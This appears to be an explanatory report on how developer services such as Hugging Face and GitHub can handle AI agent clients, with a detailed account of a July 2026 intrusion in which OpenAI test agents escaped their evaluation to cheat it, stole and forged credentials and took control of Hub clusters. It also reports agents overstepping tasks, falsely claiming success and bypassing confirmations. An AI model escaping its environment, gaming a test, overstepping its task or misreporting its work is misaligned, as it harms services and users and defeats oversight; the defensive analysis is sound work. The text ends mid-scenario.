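# Hardening model hubs, code hosts and package registries for AI agent clients

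## How shared developer services recognise and trust their clients

Model hubs, code hosts and package registries are online services that store and distribute the materials developers use to build software. A code host stores source code and the history of every change to it, so that many people can work on one project. GitHub is the best known. A package registry stores packages, which are finished pieces of software that other programs can reuse. npm is a registry for JavaScript, and PyPI is one for Python. A model hub stores AI models and datasets for reuse. The most prominent is the Hugging Face Hub, which by Hugging Face's own count holds over two million models, 1.5 million datasets and 1.5 million small AI applications.

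A client is any program that sends requests to such a service. For a long time, a person or a script written by a person controlled the client. Many clients are now AI agents, programs in which a language model chooses and carries out actions, such as shell commands or web requests, over many steps. The harness is the software that gives the model tools and runs its actions. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two common harnesses.

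### One task, three services

Suppose a developer asks an agent to make a company's help-desk program sort incoming messages by topic. The agent first clones the repository, copying the project's files and history from the code host to the developer's machine. The project relies on other people's packages, so the agent runs an install command to fetch them from the registry, along with every package they depend on, directly or indirectly. It also downloads a small model from the hub to sort the messages. After writing the new code, the agent pushes it, or uploads it to the code host, and asks the project's maintainers to accept the change. The push starts a workflow, which is a list of commands that the code host runs on its own machines to build and test the program.

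During this task, the services provided files, accepted an upload, and ran code on what the agent uploaded. Each of these jobs carries a different danger.

The main concern in serving files is capacity. A client that fetches the same large model a thousand times costs the service money and slows it down for everyone else. Services respond with rate limits, which cap how many requests a client may make in a given time. These limits can be higher where files cost little to deliver. For September 2025, Hugging Face's *Hub Rate limits* listed 3,000 file requests per five minutes for a client without an account, compared with 500 requests to the interface for searching and managing the Hub. With private files, theft is also a concern, because a download by a thief with a working credential looks like any other download.

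Uploads put other people at risk. An attacker who publishes a new version of a popular package can reach everyone who installs it, without breaking into any of their machines. Packages may also contain install scripts, which run automatically during installation. npm's client ran these scripts by default until July 2026, when version 12 turned them off by default (Gooding, 2026, *npm v12 Ships With Install Scripts Off by Default*).

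A service exposes itself to attack when it runs code on uploads. A hub opens datasets to process them, and a code host executes workflows. If an upload can make the processing program run commands, the uploader gains a foothold inside the service's network. The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face started this way, with a malicious dataset, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

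Downloading public files usually requires no login, while uploading does. But a free account is enough to upload a dataset, and the service starts processing it once it is uploaded. A service therefore has to judge its clients well before it has much reason to trust them.

### Four signals, all of them weak

A server recognises the client behind a request chiefly by its network address, a line of text describing the client, an account and an access token.

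A client's network address is where the service sends its reply. It is hard to forge, because a client that gives a false address never receives the reply, but it is a poor guide to identity. *One IP address, many users*, a Cloudflare article by Giotsas and Fayed, points out that a single IPv4 address may represent hundreds or even thousands of users, since internet providers and private networks put many customers behind one address. Blocking that address blocks all of them. A single operator can also spread requests over many addresses, which *FP-Agent* (2026), a study of agents that drive web browsers, lists among the tricks that work against basic bot detection. An address is better evidence of identity when someone has vouched for it. Under Hugging Face's *Network Security* rules, a large customer can register its company's address ranges and, after a manual check, apply for higher limits.

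The user-agent string is a short line in which a client describes itself, for example as a certain version of Chrome. The client can write anything there. *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens* (2026) used marker strings on test websites to trace which visitors were feeding which chatbots. Some of the material that reached Qwen and Reka came through visitors whose user-agent string named only an ordinary browser.

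AI agents have a reason not to identify themselves. *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* (2026) found that about one in five sites refused an agent that openly declared itself as AI, and that most of the refusals disappeared when the agent claimed to be a browser. The study covered general websites, and code hosts may well behave differently, but the same incentive applies. A service that treats declared agents worse than undeclared ones should expect about as many agents to use it, but fewer to declare themselves.

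A service could perhaps classify clients by how they behave instead of relying on what they write about themselves. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) combined request timing, technical details of the connection and behaviour on the page, and its classifier separated agents, crawlers and humans without error. No single feature was enough. However, the result comes from six agent frameworks on one test site, and developer services offer less to measure. An agent that pushes code typically runs the same command-line program as a person would, so there are no mouse movements to observe.

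An account links a name, an email address and a login to a list of things the user may read or change, and it gives the service somebody to contact or suspend. It does not establish who or what is acting, because a developer can let a laptop, a build server and several agents all work under one account. npm's *About access tokens* states that an automated workflow holding the user's credential can complete npm tasks "as you".

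That credential is the access token, a secret string that lets its holder act for an account without the password. A copy works as well as the original, and the owner may not notice the theft because they still have the original. Hugging Face's *User access tokens* warns that anyone who has a leaked token can read or write the owner's private repositories until the owner replaces it. The same page recommends a separate token for each application or use, so that the owner can cancel one without breaking the rest. Separate tokens also let the service distinguish the build server from the agent in its records, until somebody copies a token from one to the other.

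### Broad tokens and narrow ones

Anyone can use a copied token, so it matters what the token permits. A token's scope is the list of actions and resources it covers. According to GitHub's *Managing your personal access tokens*, a token never gives its holder a power that the owner lacks, so the holder can do only what both the owner's permissions and the token's scope allow. The token stops working after its expiry date.

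Suppose Ana, the developer with the help-desk program, can write to thirty repositories on GitHub, including four private ones that belong to her employer. She needs a token for her agent, and GitHub offers two types. The older "classic" type has coarse scopes. When GitHub (2022) introduced the alternative, it said classic tokens could reach every repository the user could access and were "allowed to live forever". With the newer, fine-grained type, Ana can select only the help-desk repository, let the agent change its contents and request that the changes be merged, and set the token to expire in 30 days.

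If the harness writes the token into a public log, a stranger could find it. With a classic token that has full repository scope and no expiry date, the stranger can copy the employer's four private repositories and alter all thirty until Ana notices. The fine-grained token limits the stranger to tampering with one project for at most a month. That is a much smaller problem, though still a bad one, particularly if a workflow runs whatever the stranger pushes.

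People choose the broad token partly because the narrow one cannot do everything. GitHub acknowledges that a fine-grained token does not work for contributing to a public project the user is not a member of, or for accessing several organisations at once. People probably also choose the broad token because selecting permissions is tedious and the broad token always works. Hugging Face's *Fine-Grained Token Presets* (2026) makes selection easier by offering ready-made bundles of permissions, though one of them is "Full Access".

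Expiry also has gaps, because a token in regular use can remain valid. GitHub deletes personal tokens that nobody has used for a year, which removes forgotten tokens but not one that an agent uses every day. The Hub's browser login saves a token on the user's machine. According to Hugging Face's documentation, this token expires but renews automatically for as long as the user keeps using it. An agent with access to the files on that machine may be able to use the token too.

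Two-factor authentication (2FA), a login that needs a second proof besides the password, such as a security key, stops a thief who has only the password. It does much less about a stolen token, because the point of a token is to let programs skip the login. A registry can ask for the second proof again at the moment of publishing, and npm does. But a build server has no hand with which to touch a security key. So npm has let owners create tokens that bypass 2FA. The option is off by default, and once an owner switches it on it overrides the 2FA settings of the account and of the package. (Trusted publishing, in which the registry gives a registered build workflow a short-lived credential, avoids storing such a secret at all.)

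### What changes when the client is an agent

People have long shared accounts and leaked tokens, but agents make these weaknesses matter more.

The most obvious change agents bring is a higher volume of requests. An agent can issue commands faster than anyone can type them, and its user can start twenty copies at once. If those copies run on twenty rented machines but share one token, a limit per address treats them as twenty light users, while a limit per account treats them as one very heavy user. Both counts are defensible, but they measure different things, and a service has to decide which it wants to limit.

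Agents also repeat commands after a timeout or when they lose track of earlier steps, according to Hugging Face's *Designing the hf CLI as an agent-optimized way to work* (2026), which describes how the company rebuilt its command-line tool. The company therefore made operations such as creating a repository safe to run twice. On a service without this precaution, an agent may carry out the same operation twice, and a server that is slow because it is overloaded will receive even more requests.

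Agents are less reliable than people around exposed credentials. A person who finds someone else's token in a file will often not recognise it, or will leave it alone. *SNARE* (2026), a study of coding agents that do more than their users asked, gave four pairings of agent and model an ordinary data-migration task, and all four leaked production credentials without any attacker involved. Agents may also use exposed credentials, as OpenAI reports that its own agents did with Hugging Face users' tokens in the July intrusion.

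Finally, there may be no person reading the screen. Command-line tools have traditionally asked users to confirm destructive actions, but an agent cannot press a key in reply. In agent mode, the Hub's tool therefore refuses to delete a repository and prints the name of the option that skips the confirmation. This is sensible when the user ordered the deletion, but an agent whose user did not order it can also read the message, add the option and run the command again. The safeguard now depends on the model's judgement instead of a person's.

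Users also cannot rely on the agent's own account of what happened. Hugging Face checked agents' claims against the Hub's actual state and found that they falsely reported success on solvable tasks in roughly 1 to 7 per cent of runs, depending on the agent and its tools. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) asked 73 experienced users about the ways agents depart from instructions. The failures participants rated most severe were also the ones they thought hardest to notice. These are perceptions from a small sample, but if they are even roughly right, a service should not count on users to report the worst cases promptly.

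### Three agents, one account

Ana's token could be used for three pushes in one afternoon. Her agent makes the first after finishing the help-desk feature, then goes on to make a second that deletes some old branches that looked untidy. A thief who found the token in the log uses another agent to make the third. All three requests arrive under Ana's account with a valid token, and quite possibly with identical user-agent text.

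The first agent is doing what its user asked, while the second has exceeded its task. Researchers have recently begun to measure how often agents do this. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls an action overeager if it falls outside what the user explicitly or implicitly authorised and either changes something or reads from a location listed as sensitive. In one scenario, the user asks for a tidy-up of a folder containing some rubbish and an old file with the only copy of the production passwords. Three of the four harnesses tested deleted the passwords.

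Across 500 such scenarios, the three harnesses that mostly proceed without asking overstepped in 5.4 to 27.7 per cent of runs, depending on the model. The fourth, OpenHands, which stops to ask, overstepped in 0.2 to 4.5 per cent. Because the scenarios contain deliberate traps, these figures are more useful for comparing harnesses than for estimating how often agents overstep in ordinary work. The same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, ranged from 1.1 to 27.7 per cent depending on the harness, which a code host or registry does not choose or control.

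Reports from actual use suggest much lower rates. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5 describes attempts to get around safety filters or network restrictions and, more rarely, to gain illegitimate access to a service. Together these made up fewer than 0.01 per cent of the completions the company monitored internally, and they served the user's task rather than any separate goal. In one case, an early version of the model guessed passwords after an accidental logout. It was only trying to continue its work, but that would have been little help to anyone monitoring the login page.

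The third kind of agent works for an attacker. The attacker may own the agent, as the thief does, or may hijack someone else's by prompt injection, which Anthropic defines as a malicious instruction hidden in the material that an agent processes during a task. The instruction may be in a web page or in a file from a repository that the agent has just cloned. A hijacked agent is especially difficult for a service because every signal is genuine, since the machine is Ana's, she installed the harness, and the token has never leaked.

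The second and third kinds differ in intention, which can be hard to establish even afterwards. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, told Scientific American that "rogue" fits the agents in the Hugging Face intrusion if it means behaving far beyond what OpenAI intended, rather than having malicious goals of their own. The distinction matters a great deal to anyone training models, but a service under attack has to revoke the same credentials either way.

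A code host never receives Ana's instruction to her agent, so it cannot check the agent's actions against what she wanted. It can ask clients to identify themselves better, which helps when their operators cooperate, but a hijacked agent would still identify itself correctly. It can also restrict what a token allows its holder to do. If Ana's token had only allowed new proposals to one repository, the old branches would not have been deleted in the tidy-up, and the thief would have needed the project's maintainers to approve any change.

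## The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the production systems that run Hugging Face's live Hub. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software, so it ran them without the safety filters that its customers get. In the test, called ExploitGym, an agent has to find and exploit vulnerabilities. The agents left their test environment, reached the public internet and inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test. OpenAI described the intrusion as "an attempt to cheat the evaluation" in a summary that the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) reprints in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*.

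The agents used other people's accounts and worked from a cloud machine that a third party had rented. When Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, it could tell that an autonomous agent system had carried it out, but not which model was involved or who was running it.

### How Hugging Face learned whose agents they were

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. Two days later, an internal alert led OpenAI staff to an account on an outside storage service where the agents had been leaving files, some of which contained Hugging Face credentials. On 20 July, Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of these credentials after the break-in. Its investigators had also found the storage account and the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI announced its agents' connection to the intrusion on 21 July.

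The operator was identified by comparing stolen secrets a week after the last recorded action, and this depended on OpenAI coming forward with its half of the evidence. Nothing in the requests identified the operator. Hugging Face's voluntary label for agent traffic would not have helped, because it relies on clients to declare themselves.

Hugging Face published its technical report, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI published its own report on 26 August, the same day that the research organisations METR and Redwood Research published an analysis. OpenAI had asked the two organisations to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July.

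Most of what follows relies on accounts from Hugging Face and OpenAI. The companies agree on the main events, but Hugging Face describes one agent, while OpenAI describes many, running on two models. Hugging Face took much of its evidence from logs on the rented machine that the agents used as their base, so its figures cover only what it could recover.

### Five datasets and four code repositories

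Hugging Face recovered records of about 17,600 actions by the agents, which it sorted into about 6,280 groups. The actions ran from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 on 13 July. The agents spent much of the first two days preparing elsewhere. According to OpenAI's chronology, they first obtained data from a Hugging Face machine at 04:38 on Saturday, 11 July. Over the following two days, they ran code on 41 of the workers that process uploaded datasets.

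The agents took little from Hugging Face's customers. The company found that they had read five customer datasets, which held solutions to ExploitGym and a related benchmark, CyberGym. They also saw some records of search queries. Hugging Face found no changes to public models, datasets or applications, and the packages it publishes were clean. Adrien Carreira, who helped write the company's timeline, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

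The agents downloaded four of Hugging Face's own private code repositories and collected credentials for its databases, cloud accounts, private network and staff messaging system. They also copied some private data into public datasets on the Hub, in at least one case after encrypting it.

The accounts differ slightly on whether the agents altered any code. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary by an IT company, reports that Hugging Face's review found no unauthorised commits or branches. OpenAI describes agents changing a private repository, proposing the change as a draft and triggering automated tests of it. The proposal was then closed and the branch deleted, and the change never reached a release. Both accounts can be right if Hugging Face was describing what remained afterwards.

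The harm was small mainly because the agents were looking for test answers. They had write access to Hugging Face's source code and administrator rights in its clusters, the groups of machines that run its services. An attacker with the same access would have been well placed to try tampering with a popular model.

### Fourteen working tokens in a public dataset

On 10 July, an agent found 14 Hugging Face users' access tokens in a public dataset on the Hub. The users had presumably left them there by accident, perhaps in code or a log that ended up in the data. The agent confirmed that the accounts had write access and passed the tokens to other agents.

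OpenAI's agents had gained write access through exposed Hugging Face tokens about six weeks before the July intrusion. On 26 May, during unrelated work, they found six exposed tokens, created a repository with them and set up a small application on the Hub that relayed web traffic. OpenAI has no evidence that this was connected to the July intrusion. SecurityWeek reported that a security startup had already found more than 1,600 Hugging Face tokens exposed in code in late 2023.

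The most direct remedy is for the Hub to search public uploads for its own tokens and cancel any it finds. The tokens are easy to search for because they start with the same few characters. Hugging Face is unusually well placed to do this because it stores the files and can check the tokens against its own records. After a breach in 2024, the company said it had expanded its system for finding and cancelling leaked tokens. It is unclear what that system covered by July 2026, but it missed these fourteen tokens.

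Searching works best for credentials that people expose by accident. The agents scrambled the credentials they stole before storing them on public services. According to noze, a plain search of the logs recovered only a quarter of the secrets that investigators eventually found, and a plain search of public datasets would presumably do no better.

By August 2026, Hugging Face's documentation described a way for anyone who finds a leaked token to cancel it, without having any rights over the account. The service gives the same reply whether or not the token exists, so a thief cannot use it to find out which tokens work. The owner gets an email and has to create a new token. A researcher or a well-behaved agent that found a batch of tokens could use this to cancel them, but it depends on someone honest finding them first.

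Narrower scopes would have made the tokens less useful to the agents even if nobody cancelled them. A read-only token cannot upload anything, but a token with write access to only one dataset would still have let an agent upload a malicious file there, and the Hub would have opened it. Limiting a token to one repository therefore protects the owner's other repositories much better than it protects the Hub. Expiry dates would have helped if the tokens had expired by 10 July, which depends on how long leaked secrets usually stay valid.

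An attacker without a stolen token would probably have lost little time, because a free account is enough to upload a dataset. The tokens made it possible to skip registration and act under real users' names. OpenAI reports that the agents combined exposed credentials with flaws in the Hub, but it does not report which token was used to upload which dataset. Cancelling all fourteen tokens would have removed a convenient way in but left the more serious weakness in place.

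### Opening strangers' files beside production secrets

When a user uploads a dataset to the Hub, a pool of programs called workers automatically opens it to show visitors the first rows on a web page. Datasets come in many formats, some of them complicated, and the workers have to interpret whatever the uploader has written. In July 2026, the workers also held credentials for Hugging Face's production systems.

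The agents found three kinds of flaw in this arrangement within about twelve hours on 11 July. The first was a file disclosure. Some data formats let a dataset refer to material stored elsewhere, and the worker followed such a reference to files on its own machine, including its secrets. According to noze, Hugging Face had restricted which web addresses a dataset could refer to, but had not restricted references to local files. Another flaw caused a worker to return a piece of neighbouring memory along with the data. The most serious was a template injection, in which the worker ran text in a dataset's configuration as instructions.

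In its 16 July disclosure, Hugging Face described both of the entry routes it knew about as ways of running code. It later corrected this in its timeline, which showed that one of them only read files. Blocking code execution alone would therefore have left the credentials readable. The agents had live production credentials by 05:04 on 11 July, eleven hours before they ran their first command on a worker.

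Hugging Face could fix each flaw separately, and it closed the routes used in the attack. But a service that opens complicated files from strangers should expect more flaws of the same kind, particularly when agents can search for them all day. Removing the secrets from the workers would have reduced the damage from all three flaws, including the memory flaw, which a review of dataset formats might easily have missed.

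Workers need some access to do their job. For example, a program must be able to download a private dataset to prepare a preview of it. One solution is to have a program with credentials fetch the dataset and pass it to a second program without credentials, which opens the file in a sealed environment and returns only the rows. The service then discards that environment. This requires extra machines and time, which may be why services put it off, but it would leave very little that code in a malicious file could steal.

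A worker that needs a credential can be given one that covers only the dataset it is processing. The credentials in July were broader. OpenAI reports that one agent used a dataset server credential, which other agents had already shared, to read ten protected rows from a dataset on the Hub. A credential limited to a single job would not have given it access to those rows.

Network restrictions are also difficult to design. A list of approved websites for Hugging Face's workers would almost certainly have included the Hub, since the datasets are there. But the agents sent commands to the workers through a public dataset on the Hub, and the workers uploaded their results there. Letting workers read datasets but not write to them would have been more useful, since preparing a preview does not require a worker to publish anything under a user's account.

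Hugging Face would still have needed to keep the code away from the rest of its systems. OpenAI followed this principle when it repaired its own research environment, and now requires untrusted code to run inside virtual machines with two independent layers of network restrictions. A model hub has at least as good a reason to isolate uploads in the same way, because it accepts them from anyone with an account.

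### From one worker to administrator rights

According to OpenAI, the agents went from running their first command on a single worker to having administrator access across several clusters in under 13 hours. They did this mostly by collecting credentials that worked in more places than necessary.

Cloud companies run a metadata service that provides a machine with information about itself and can issue it temporary credentials. The workers could reach this service, so the agents obtained the underlying machine's credentials. According to noze, Hugging Face blocked access to the service from the workers' containers after the incident. An earlier block would have closed one of the agents' main routes out of the worker, though they had already found other secrets there.

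Later that evening, they reached a credential for a connector, a program that gives staff access to the company's clusters. A configuration error had put the connector's account in a group with full administrator rights, so the stolen credential gave them access to several clusters at once. Operators can catch this kind of error by listing every account with administrator rights and checking whether each one needs them. Without such a review, the error can go unnoticed for years because it doesn't stop anything from working.

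The agents also obtained a key for Hugging Face's private network and used it to enrol an outside machine, which let them bypass the network restrictions on the company's source code. The stolen key would have been much less useful if Hugging Face had required a person to approve each new machine, or had issued single-use keys that expired quickly.

The agents also used a stolen signing key to forge tokens, which they used to download a 731-megabyte private file. A service signs the tokens it issues with such a key, so anyone who has the key can make new tokens that look genuine. Cancelling individual tokens or giving them short lives does not solve this, because the thief can make more. The key has to be kept where a dataset worker cannot reach it.

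noze concludes that "the chain broke on identities, not on code". That seems right for this part of the intrusion, although the agents would have had no worker to start from without the flaws in dataset processing. Hugging Face came to a similar view. On the discussion site Tildes, skybrian, in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the company's list of weaknesses: unsafe dataset processing, exposed cloud metadata, overly broad access and long-lived credentials. Hugging Face added that a capable human attacker could have found and exploited the same ones.

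### What a rate limit could have noticed

The agents differed from a human attacker mainly in how many things they tried. The recovered actions span just under 108 hours and average about 163 an hour. The busiest day in noze's daily counts was 11 July, with 7,677 actions, or about 320 an hour.

The agents averaged 27 actions every five minutes that day, which is more than a person could sustain for that long but a light load for a large web service. Even if every action had been a search or management request to the Hub from a single address, the total would have been about a twentieth of the 500 requests per five minutes that the September 2025 limits allowed a client without an account.

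Many of the actions were not requests to the Hub. Some were commands on the rented machine, and others ran inside Hugging Face's own systems, where a public rate limit does not apply. The average also hides bursts, and one command can send hundreds of requests, so the agents may have hit a limit occasionally. But they could spread the work over several accounts, and a limit low enough to stop them would also have stopped many ordinary users.

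Hugging Face would have learned more from narrower counts, such as how often each worker fetched the same file. The program that the agents installed on compromised workers checked a public dataset for new commands every five seconds, or 720 times an hour per worker. That is modest traffic, but a dataset worker has no obvious reason to fetch the same small file that often. Hugging Face could also have counted how many accounts' tokens arrived from one address in a short time. A high count would justify a closer look but not a block, because an office or university might innocently produce the same pattern.

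According to noze, several of Hugging Face's security tools produced signals during the attack, but the company did not raise their severity as it should have, and nobody connected them in time. The successful attempts were scattered among a large number of failed ones, which made the signals harder to connect. The agents took too few actions to trip a rate limit, but far more than people could read one by one.

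### A reader credential that could write

OpenAI had made its own mistake with credentials, one that any company using a package registry could repeat. Its test machines fetched software through an internal mirror, a server that keeps local copies of packages from public registries. By design, many of the workloads shared a credential for the mirror. Installing a package requires only read access, but the credential also let the agents store files there, and from May they did so without exploiting any flaw. OpenAI's chronology refers to "shared reader credentials", so the name may have suggested less access than the credential gave.

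A mirror that accepted no writes from these workloads would have prevented this misuse. If each workload had had its own credential, staff could have seen which one was writing and cut it off without stopping the rest. Separate credentials would also have let the mirror limit each workload's activity, whereas a limit on a shared credential slows down every client that uses it. Such limits mattered because heavy agent activity made the mirror unavailable on 4 July.

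OpenAI then removed the shared credential from new workloads and restricted the kinds of request agents could make. Within days the agents got past the rebuilt mirror through a different flaw. A read-only credential would have helped, but it would not have contained these agents by itself. OpenAI concluded that "no single control should ever be assumed to be fully robust".

A company that copies one Hugging Face write token into all its build jobs has much the same arrangement. The Hub offered alternatives before the intrusion. In June 2026, Hugging Face's *Changelog* (2026) announced trusted publishing for models. The same month, the company introduced service accounts, which belong to an organisation rather than a person and accept only fine-grained tokens. Only organisations on the Enterprise plan can use them.

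### Repairs, refusals and token defaults

Hugging Face closed the dataset flaws, rebuilt the compromised machines, replaced the affected credentials and tightened the rules on what can run in its clusters. The attack had spread over a weekend, and the company changed its alerts so that serious ones reach staff within minutes on any day of the week. As a precaution, it advised users to replace their tokens and check their accounts for unfamiliar activity.

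These repairs address most of the steps the agents took. The disclosure does not mention moving production secrets away from the workers, although its "additional guardrails" could include that, and Hugging Face may have done it since. Moving the secrets would probably do more to protect against undiscovered flaws than any other change to dataset processing.

Hugging Face wanted to use AI models to analyse the attack because reading more than 17,000 recorded events by hand was impractical. It first tried leading commercial models, which meant sending them real attack commands and malicious code. The providers' safety filters, which could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, blocked the requests. noze identifies the models as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable.

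Like a hub dealing with an unfamiliar client, the providers had no reliable evidence of who was asking, and the material was the same whoever sent it. The agents that carried out the attack came from a test in which OpenAI had deliberately turned such filters off.

Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a model with downloadable weights, and ran it on its own machines. The work took hours instead of the usual days, and running the model locally kept the stolen credentials from leaving the company. Hugging Face advised other defenders to choose a capable model that they can run themselves and to check it before they need it. It did not take the experience as an argument against safety filters.

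Hugging Face has changed the types of token it offers less than the systems behind them. In its statement on the 2024 breach, quoted by SecurityWeek, it said it planned to retire its older read and write tokens "in the near future", once fine-grained tokens could do everything the older ones could. Two years later it still offered the older tokens, though it recommended fine-grained ones for production use. An organisation on a paid team plan on the Hub can refuse the older types for its own repositories, but this setting is off by default.

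Hugging Face released the ready-made permission bundles for fine-grained tokens on 14 July, the day after the last recorded action. Given that date, it probably did not design them in response to the intrusion. The bundles include a read-only option, which would have been enough for many agents that only download models. Users still have to choose the narrow bundle over the broad one.

Hugging Face's *Changelog* also lists passkeys, which let users sign in with a fingerprint or a security key instead of a password. Like other login protections, they do little to stop someone from using a leaked token. In August 2026, a user could still create a plain write token that covered every repository they could change.

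## Hugging Face's voluntary label for agent traffic

Since 3 April 2026, many AI agent requests to the Hub have carried a short label naming the harness, such as agent/claude-code. The label lets Hugging Face see which agents use its service and how heavily. It is accurate only if the software identifies itself truthfully, so it is useful for counting agents but not for deciding what they may do.

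### From the harness to the request

The label starts with an environment variable on the user's machine. An environment variable is a named piece of text that a program can set and that the programs it starts normally inherit. Claude Code sets one called CLAUDECODE, and Codex sets one called CODEX_SANDBOX, so when either agent runs a command to download a model, that command inherits the variable.

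The command often uses huggingface_hub, Hugging Face's Python library, which also underlies its command-line tool, hf. The library downloads a public registry from the Hub that lists which variable belongs to which harness, and keeps a copy for 24 hours. The detection code distributed with the library (Hugging Face, 2026) checks the registry in order and stops at the first harness that matches. It then adds "agent/" and that harness's name to the user-agent string of its requests to the Hub.

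A harness can also identify itself through AI_AGENT or AGENT, two variables that any tool may use. If one of these contains a name that isn't in the registry, and no other variable matches, the library adds agent/unknown. It adds no label if it finds no relevant variable, or if it can't fetch the registry within three seconds and has no older copy to use. An agent on a slow connection can therefore look like an ordinary script even if its harness identifies itself.

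The registry is a file in one of Hugging Face's public code repositories, and anyone who makes a harness can propose an entry. Hugging Face's *Agents* guide asks for a name and a way to detect the harness, with an optional description and links to its documentation and source code. By 25 August 2026, the registry listed 25 harnesses. Installed copies of the library pick up a new entry within a day, so neither the maker nor the user has to update it.

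Some entries detect the place where an agent might be working rather than the agent itself. Warp, for example, is a terminal with a built-in agent, and the registry recognises it by a variable that names the terminal. A person who types a download command into Warp would probably count as an agent. Requests can also be mislabelled through inheritance. If an agent starts a three-day training job, the job's requests can keep the label long after the agent has stopped.

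### Early counts and a sudden "unknown" majority

In early June 2026, Hugging Face reported about 39,500 users and 48.6 million requests for Claude Code since April, and 34,800 users and 36.4 million requests for Codex. That works out at roughly 1,230 requests per Claude Code user and 1,050 per Codex user. Hugging Face now publishes a dataset of agent usage as well, but it contains only each harness's share of the labelled traffic, by month and by day. The monthly shares of requests moved sharply:

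| Harness | April 2026 | May 2026 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67.8% | 6.4% | 23.9% |
| Codex | 10.4% | 14.1% | 19.8% |
| Cursor CLI | 9.0% | 15.4% | 10.2% |
| Unknown | 4.5% | 59.8% | 37.7% |
| All others | 8.3% | 4.2% | 8.4% |

In July, Claude Code's share of the traffic was back at 44.4 per cent and nearly a quarter came from unnamed harnesses, according to *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), The AI Wire's summary of a Hugging Face report. A labelling fault probably caused much of the movement in these shares, though The AI Wire reads the swings as a sign of "a market with no incumbent".

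In late April, Anthropic changed Claude Code so that it also set AI_AGENT, which allowed GitHub's command-line tool to recognise it. The documentation of another detection library, *is-ai-agent 0.5.0*, gives claude-code_2-1-201_agent, which includes a version number, as an example of the value Claude Code uses. The code that Hugging Face (2026) was distributing in May checked AI_AGENT first and returned "unknown" for any value not on its list. The library therefore stopped before checking Claude Code's own variable, which Claude Code was still setting.

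The figures for users fit this explanation closely. Claude Code's share of users fell from 54.1 per cent in April to 5.8 per cent in May, then rose to 25.4 per cent in June. Claude Code and "unknown" together made up 60.3, 60.0 and 60.5 per cent in those months. The total would be unlikely to stay this steady if tens of thousands of people had left Claude Code for unregistered tools and then started to come back.

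The recovery also fits this explanation. In June, version 1.19.0 of Hugging Face's `huggingface-hub` library on PyPI replaced the built-in list with the downloadable registry, and by July the code checked Claude Code's own variable before falling back to "unknown". People who had not updated the library would have kept appearing as "unknown" for a while.

Hugging Face does not mention this fault in its notes on the dataset. It warns that April's figures reflect harnesses adding detection at different times, and advises readers to start comparisons in May. If the explanation above is right, May is a misleading starting point for Claude Code, because most of the rapid growth it would show by June or July would come from the repair of the fault.

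The fault arose because several tools had started using the same variable without agreeing on its contents. In January 2026, ianlet's *Proposal* had suggested a standard variable for agents, modelled on the CI=true setting that build servers use to identify themselves. Vercel, a web hosting company, offers a detection package that inspired Hugging Face's first version. GitHub records agent use in the user-agent text of its own command-line tool, and GitLab's *feat(api): detect coding agents in User-Agent header* describes a similar label. A harness can now identify itself to several services with one setting, but a change made for one service can distort another's figures.

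### Agents that the figures miss

Only requests made through the Python library can get a label, so an agent that contacts the Hub with curl, a common program for sending web requests, does not appear in the dataset. Using curl is not suspicious, since agents that Hugging Face tested without its hf tool used curl or the Python library for the same work.

The dataset therefore cannot show what fraction of the Hub's traffic comes from agents. The table omits agents that use curl and agents whose operators have removed the variable. The "unknown" group contains requests that have a label but no recognised name, so it is not an estimate of this missing traffic.

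A harness's share can also fall while its traffic grows. If it sends two million of ten million labelled requests one month and four million of forty million the next, its traffic doubles but its share drops from 20 to 10 per cent. Hugging Face can see the totals, but the dataset gives only percentages, so outsiders cannot use it to work out how much load any harness puts on the Hub. A harness's rank is a poor guide to its general popularity, because a widely used agent may have little reason to download models.

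### Counting, contacting and formatting

Even with these gaps, the label helps Hugging Face run the Hub. In June, Cursor's command-line agent sent 10.2 per cent of labelled requests but had only 6.3 per cent of users. Google's Antigravity had about as many users, 6.4 per cent, but sent only 2.7 per cent of requests. The average Cursor CLI user therefore accounted for about four times as many requests as the average Antigravity user. The comparison is rough because the user figures cover only people who had logged in, but it indicates which agents a company should examine first when planning capacity.

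The registry also gives Hugging Face someone to contact. Suppose a new version of a harness has a bug that makes it download the same file repeatedly. The Hub's staff would see thousands of accounts become busier at once, which could have many causes. If most of the extra requests carried the same harness's name, staff could follow the link in the registry and report the bug to the harness's maker. A single fix would then help all of those users, and Hugging Face would not have to suspend their accounts.

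In return for registering, makers get their harness listed under its own name on a public leaderboard, with links to their project, while unregistered tools are grouped as "unknown". This is a fairly small reward, but registration requires little more than a short entry in a file.

The hf tool uses the same detection to adapt its output to the reader. A person who lists models sees an aligned table, shortened to fit the screen. An agent gets every field in full, without colours or padding, and often a suggestion for the next command. In Hugging Face's tests, Claude Code running Sonnet 4.6 scored 94 per cent for task success with the hf tool and a short command reference, compared with 84 per cent when it used curl or the Python library. For Codex running GPT-5.5, the difference was one percentage point. These results cover the whole tool, so they do not show how much the formatting contributed.

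The tool detects the agent on the user's own machine, so it can format output without sending the Hub a label. Mistakes also matter much less than in a security check. If the tool misidentifies a person as an agent, the person sees a dense list and can switch to the ordinary format with one option.

### The same download from three clients

Suppose Ana's employer keeps its finished help-desk model in a private repository on the Hub. One night, three clients download it, all using the same access token.

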